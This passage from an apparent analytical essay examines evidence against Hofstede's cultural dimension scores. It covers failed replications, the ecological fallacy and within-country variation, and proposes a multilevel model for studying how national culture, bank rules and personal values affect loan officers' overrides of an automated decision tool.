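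Hofstede also counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other data, such as national income and inequality. The count would mean more if we knew how many correlations researchers had tried, since testing 8,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 400 significant results by chance. McSweeney (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, re-examined a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications to show the scores' predictive power, and concluded that the case showed none. This is a reason to check the correlations too, though one bad case study doesn't refute them.

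Hofstede himself proposed a fair standard, which is that a dimension has to explain and predict behaviour, and researchers should be ready to drop it when it no longer does. He also acknowledged that different replications had confirmed different dimensions.

### Uncertainty avoidance outside IBM

The most damaging tests of uncertainty avoidance come from Michael Minkov, who co-wrote the 2010 edition of Hofstede's book *Cultures and Organizations*, though his first result was favourable. In 2014, he and Hofstede published *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples*, which used survey data from 25 European countries and Israel. Their new measure correlated at .81 with the original scores across 17 countries. With so few countries, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .54 to .93, but even .54 would be respectable.

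Uncertainty avoidance did much worse outside Europe. *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (Minkov, 2017) used a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries and found that the parts of uncertainty avoidance do not form a single dimension. Approval of restrictive rules and laws was associated with collectivism but not with national anxiety. The Uncertainty Avoidance Index (UAI) also failed to predict several things it should, including how much people value job security and how much they trust others.

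The finding about trust is open to dispute. *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (Beugelsdijk and Welzel, 2018) reports a correlation of −.53 across 65 countries between the UAI and the share of people who say that most people can be trusted. The results may disagree because Minkov wanted predictions to hold after adjusting for other differences between countries.

Minkov and Kaasa (2021), in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, used questions about work goals and work stress, put to more than 50,000 people in 47 countries. This answers a possible objection that general social surveys are the wrong place to look for a dimension built from questions about work. Uncertainty avoidance again failed to replicate, and they call it a misleading artefact of the IBM data. Merritt also needed new questions to recover it among pilots.

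Uncertainty avoidance might still appear among educated employees of large organisations, who include most radiologists and loan officers, even if it disappears in samples of whole populations. The UAI would then still be usable in studies of oversight, but researchers would first have to show that this pattern exists.

If Minkov is right, the UAI combines measures that have little to do with one another. Suppose that in each of two countries, 40% of employees plan to leave within five years. Employees in the first country are more tense, averaging 2.6 on how often they feel nervous (1 means always), compared with 3.2 in the second. Employees in the first country are also less strict about rules, averaging 3.2 on whether employees should keep them (1 means strongly agree), compared with 2.4 in the second. Hofstede's formula gives both countries a UAI of 60. Tension and strictness about rules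 can lead to opposite predictions about overrides, and the score does not show which prediction applies.

### Power distance and individualism

Power distance has a better record, including a correlation of .87 in Merritt's pilot study, but Hofstede's most recent questionnaire does not measure it well. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* reports answers to the questionnaire from 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Power distance scores calculated from these answers correlated at only .17 with the official scores across the 51 countries that had both.

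Answers to the four questions were also inconsistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, normally lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually want at least .70. Hofstede's original power distance scale had an alpha of .84, while the new one had an alpha of −.71, so answers to some of its questions tended to move in opposite directions. The question about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss correlated at only .14 with the official scores, which is a problem for the idea that PDI predicts overrides through fear of managers.

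The samples were young, but they reproduced countries' scores on another set of values reasonably well, so the questionnaire is more likely to be the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence against new studies that use the questionnaire than against the original PDI. Chan and Harris used the same questionnaire, which may explain why their Western pilots scored higher on power distance than their Asian colleagues.

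A different problem with the original PDI is that it overlaps with individualism. Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman (2021), in *Does Culture Matter?*, reported a correlation of −.67 between the two and left power distance out of their study of app reviews for that reason. Beugelsdijk and Welzel ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, on Hofstede's six dimensions in 62 countries and found that power distance and individualism were opposite ends of a single factor. Minkov likewise treats power distance as one facet of individualism and collectivism. Hofstede kept them apart because he considered them different ideas, which they are, but countries that score high on one mostly score low on the other.

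The overlap between individualism and power distance can account for power distance's correlation with AI readiness. Komatsu and colleagues found that readiness correlates at .55 with individualism and −.38 with power distance. If power distance were related to readiness only through individualism, we would expect a correlation of about −.37, which is the correlation between the two dimensions (−.67) times .55. The match is partly luck, because the −.67 comes from a different set of countries. Still, power distance explains almost nothing about readiness beyond what individualism explains, as Komatsu and colleagues' joint regression also suggested.

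### Scores from around 1970

The age of the scores is a less serious problem than it looks. Van Hoorn, Maseland and Beugelsdijk (2021), in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?*, compared two birth cohorts in the World Values Survey. Power distance had fallen on average and individualism had risen, but countries had mostly kept their positions relative to one another. Gert Jan Hofstede, Geert Hofstede's son, accepts in *Cultures change. So what?* that power distance fell during the 20th century.

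If every country's PDI fell by 15 points, the correlation between PDI and override rates would stay the same, but some countries would move from "high" to "low". The Culture Factor suggests 50 as a rule-of-thumb boundary, so a country that dropped from 60 to 45 would change category without changing its rank. The company's October 2023 update covered individualism and long-term orientation, so it did not fix this category problem for PDI or UAI.

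Beugelsdijk and Welzel found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of 495,011 people, born between 1900 and 1999, from 110 countries. Younger generations were more individualistic, but roughly half of the variation between countries reflected lasting national differences. Beugelsdijk and Welzel mostly chose survey questions whose country averages already correlated at .5 or more with one of Hofstede's scores. This guaranteed some agreement, so their dimensions are not fully independent evidence for his.

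### The ecological fallacy

Hofstede designed his dimensions for comparing nations. In *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, Brewer and Venaik (2012) criticise researchers and teachers for continuing to apply them to individuals. They explain in a later article, *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, that survey answers that correlate across national averages need not correlate in the same way among individuals or organisations. For example, countries with more nervous employees may also have more employees who plan to stay in their jobs, even if the most nervous employees within each office are the most likely to plan to leave.

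The same reversal could happen with overrides. In this invented example, some loan officers in each country are afraid to contradict their boss:

| | Officers who are afraid | Override rate, afraid | Override rate, not afraid | Average override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 11% | 9% | 9.4% |
| Country B | 80% | 6% | 4% | 5.6% |

In both countries, the more fearful officers override the tool more often than their colleagues do, perhaps because their bosses dislike it. Yet officers in Country B are more fearful on average and override less than those in the other country, which could be because a law in Country B makes overriding slow. Someone comparing only the national averages would wrongly conclude that fear makes officers accept the tool's recommendations. If a bank then hired less fearful officers to increase overrides, it would reduce them.

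Venaik and Brewer (2013) conclude in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* that nobody should use the scores to infer how individuals, managers or organisations behave. People also differ widely within countries, which is a second reason not to apply the scores to individuals.

### How much people within a country differ

Gerhart and Fang (2005), in *National culture and human resource management*, re-analysed Hofstede's data and objected to his reliance on statistical significance, because in a survey of 116,000 people even a correlation of .006 is significant. They asked instead how much of the variation in people's answers their country explains.

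Country explains very little of the variation in individuals' answers. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, put Gerhart and Fang's estimates at 1–7% for the questions behind the dimensions, while McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) gives their result as approximately 2–4%. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2%. These estimates imply that at least 93% of the variation is between people in the same country.

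Taras and colleagues found a larger share of the variation in values between countries, about 20%, in 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework. The other 80% was within countries. Measurement may explain part of the difference. Answers to a single question contain a lot of random noise, which counts as variation within countries, and a scale of several questions averages some of it out. Studies that compare, say, students in one country with managers in another would also exaggerate the differences between countries, whereas Hofstede compared people in similar jobs.

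Taras and colleagues also suggest that culture may be better described by profession and social class than by country. If so, a Polish radiologist might have more in common with an Italian radiologist than with a Polish job-centre counsellor.

### From a country score to one decision

How much would a difference between two countries tell a bank about one loan officer? Suppose the countries have equal populations and account for 5% of the variance in a value such as uncertainty avoidance. Each country's average is then half the gap away from the overall average, so:

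0.05 = (gap / 2)²

The gap between the two countries' averages is 2 × √0.05, or about 0.45 standard deviations. If the value has a normal distribution with the same spread in both countries, a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Next, suppose the value correlates at .13 with trust in automation, as uncertainty avoidance did among Chien's students. The expected gap in trust is 0.13 × 0.45, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger differences between countries:

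| Share of variance between the two countries | Gap in the value (standard deviations) | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher | Expected gap in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 56% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 63% | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 76% | 0.12 |

If the gap in trust between two countries were 0.06, a random person from the higher-trust country would be more trusting than a random person from the other about 52% of the time. A study would need about 4,700 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, whereas Chien's experiment had 120.

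The effect on behaviour would be smaller still. In Taiwan, students' trust correlated at .19 with how often they followed the target finder. If the value affected overrides only by changing trust, the countries would differ by about 0.011 standard deviations in how often people follow a tool. For officers whose override rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, this difference is roughly one decision in 2,200. Poor questionnaires weaken correlations, so the real effect may be larger. But even if the value and trust correlated at .20, the countries would differ in trust by only 0.09 standard deviations.

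Values can still help predict what people do. Taras, Kirkman and Steel combined 598 studies of Hofstede's dimensions in 2010 and, according to Beugelsdijk and Welzel, found that individualism was the best predictor. Taras and colleagues cite the same review among those that found values predict work-related outcomes better than demographics or personality do. But a person's own values are a much better guide to that person than her country's average is. In the 5% example, country averages correlate with individuals' values at only √0.05, or .22.

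Correlations between countries can be much larger than correlations between people because averaging removes personal differences. When 5% of the variance lies between countries, the average of 400 people's answers per country has a reliability of about .95, calculated as 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/400). A country's average can therefore be accurate even though hardly anyone there matches it. This may be partly why, in the survey by Viberg and colleagues, Hofstede's UAI correlated much more strongly with countries' average trust in AI than teachers' own uncertainty avoidance did with their own trust.

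### Norms that personal questionnaires miss

The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that culture acts only through each person's own values. A loan officer may have no respect for hierarchy and still confirm the tool's recommendations, because everyone in her branch does and her manager asks questions when somebody doesn't. A questionnaire about her values would not measure that pressure. The Culture Factor similarly defends country scores by arguing that everyone in a country has grown up within its culture, whatever their personality.

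Shared norms could also explain why Chien's Turkish students scored lowest on power distance despite Turkey's high PDI. The students reported their own values, while the PDI is based largely on descriptions of workplaces. If norms are what matter, the PDI may be the better measure, although it describes IBM offices of half a century ago. Asking officers whether their own manager punishes overrides would be better than either.

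Norms also differ between workplaces in the same country. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, re-analysed GLOBE's survey of values and practices, which covered 17,730 managers in 951 organisations and 62 countries. On average, country explained 23% of the variation in organisations' practices, and GLOBE's measures of national culture explained only 6%. The rest of the country effect could come from laws, education, collective bargaining or other national differences.

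Country explained 28% of the variation in organisations' power distance practices, and national power distance explained 9%. Country also explained 26% of the variation in uncertainty avoidance practices, but national uncertainty avoidance had no significant relationship with them. So a country's power distance gives some indication of how hierarchical a bank there will be, but 72% of the variation in power distance practices is between organisations in the same country.

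Gerhart also describes a study by Nelson and Gopalan of 288 organisations in the United States, Brazil and India. Only 59 had a culture that matched the national one, while 67 clearly rejected it and 162 shared some of its values and rejected others. Organisations should have the least freedom to differ from the national culture where people in a country resemble one another, as in a culturally tight society. Gerhart could not test this because neither Hofstede nor GLOBE published how much people vary within each country.

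Hofstede's own research on 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands supports this. The units differed little in values but a lot in practices. He thought managers could change practices if they gave them enough attention. A bank that wants more overrides could therefore stop requiring written justifications for them, without waiting for its staff to feel differently about authority.

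The norms argument can be tested directly by measuring how much of the variation in overrides lies between countries. National culture cannot explain more than that share, whether it works through values, norms or institutions. The share was only about 0.3% in Chien's drone task, but it could be much larger in a real bank, where managers and colleagues can disapprove.

### A model with three levels

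A multilevel model separates differences between countries, organisations and people. Suppose loan officers in many banks and countries use the same tool on similar applications. A simple model of one officer's override rate would be:

overrides = *a* + *b* × PDI + *c* × (rule − country average) + *d* × (value − workplace average) + *u* + *v* + *e*

Here *a* is a constant and PDI is the score of the officer's country. "Rule" is 1 if her bank requires a written justification for every override and 0 otherwise, and the country average of "Rule" is the share of banks there that require one. "Value" is her CVSCALE score for power distance, which the model compares with the average among her colleagues. The last three terms are what remains unexplained about her country (*u*), her bank (*v*) and herself (*e*).

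Each of the other terms needs a different comparison. The last column shows how much data a study would have if it covered 30 countries, ten banks in each country and 20 officers in each bank:

| Term | Question | Comparison needed | Units available |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | Do officers override less in high-PDI countries? | Countries with different scores | 30 countries |
| *c* | Do written justifications reduce overrides? | Banks in the same country with different rules | 300 banks |
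| *d* | Do officers who accept hierarchy override less? | Colleagues in the same bank with different values | 6,000 officers |

With 6,000 officers, the study could detect even a weak relationship between personal values and overrides. For PDI it would have only 30 data points, one per country, so the correlation with countries' average override rates would need to reach about .36 to be significant. The model would also need to include wealth and banking law, since either could produce a misleading value of *b*.

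Subtracting the country average from the rule lets the estimated effect of culture include any effect it has through workplace rules. Suppose officers override 8% of recommendations where no justification is required and 4% where one is. If 20% of banks require justifications in a low-PDI country and 70% do in a high-PDI one, the average override rates are 7.2% and 5.2%. Officers under the same rule behave identically in both countries, so a model that included the rule without subtracting the average would find no effect of PDI. The model above attributes the difference of two percentage points to *b*, which is right if power distance is why more banks in the high-PDI country adopted the rule.

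If power distance works through fear of managers, the rule should also reduce overrides more in high-PDI countries. Testing this requires adding the term *f* × PDI × (rule − country average) and including banks with and without the rule in every country. A multinational bank with one tool and one set of rules would be a convenient place to estimate *b*, much as IBM was for Hofstede. But its data could not be used to estimate *c* or *f*, because all its branches would have the same rule.
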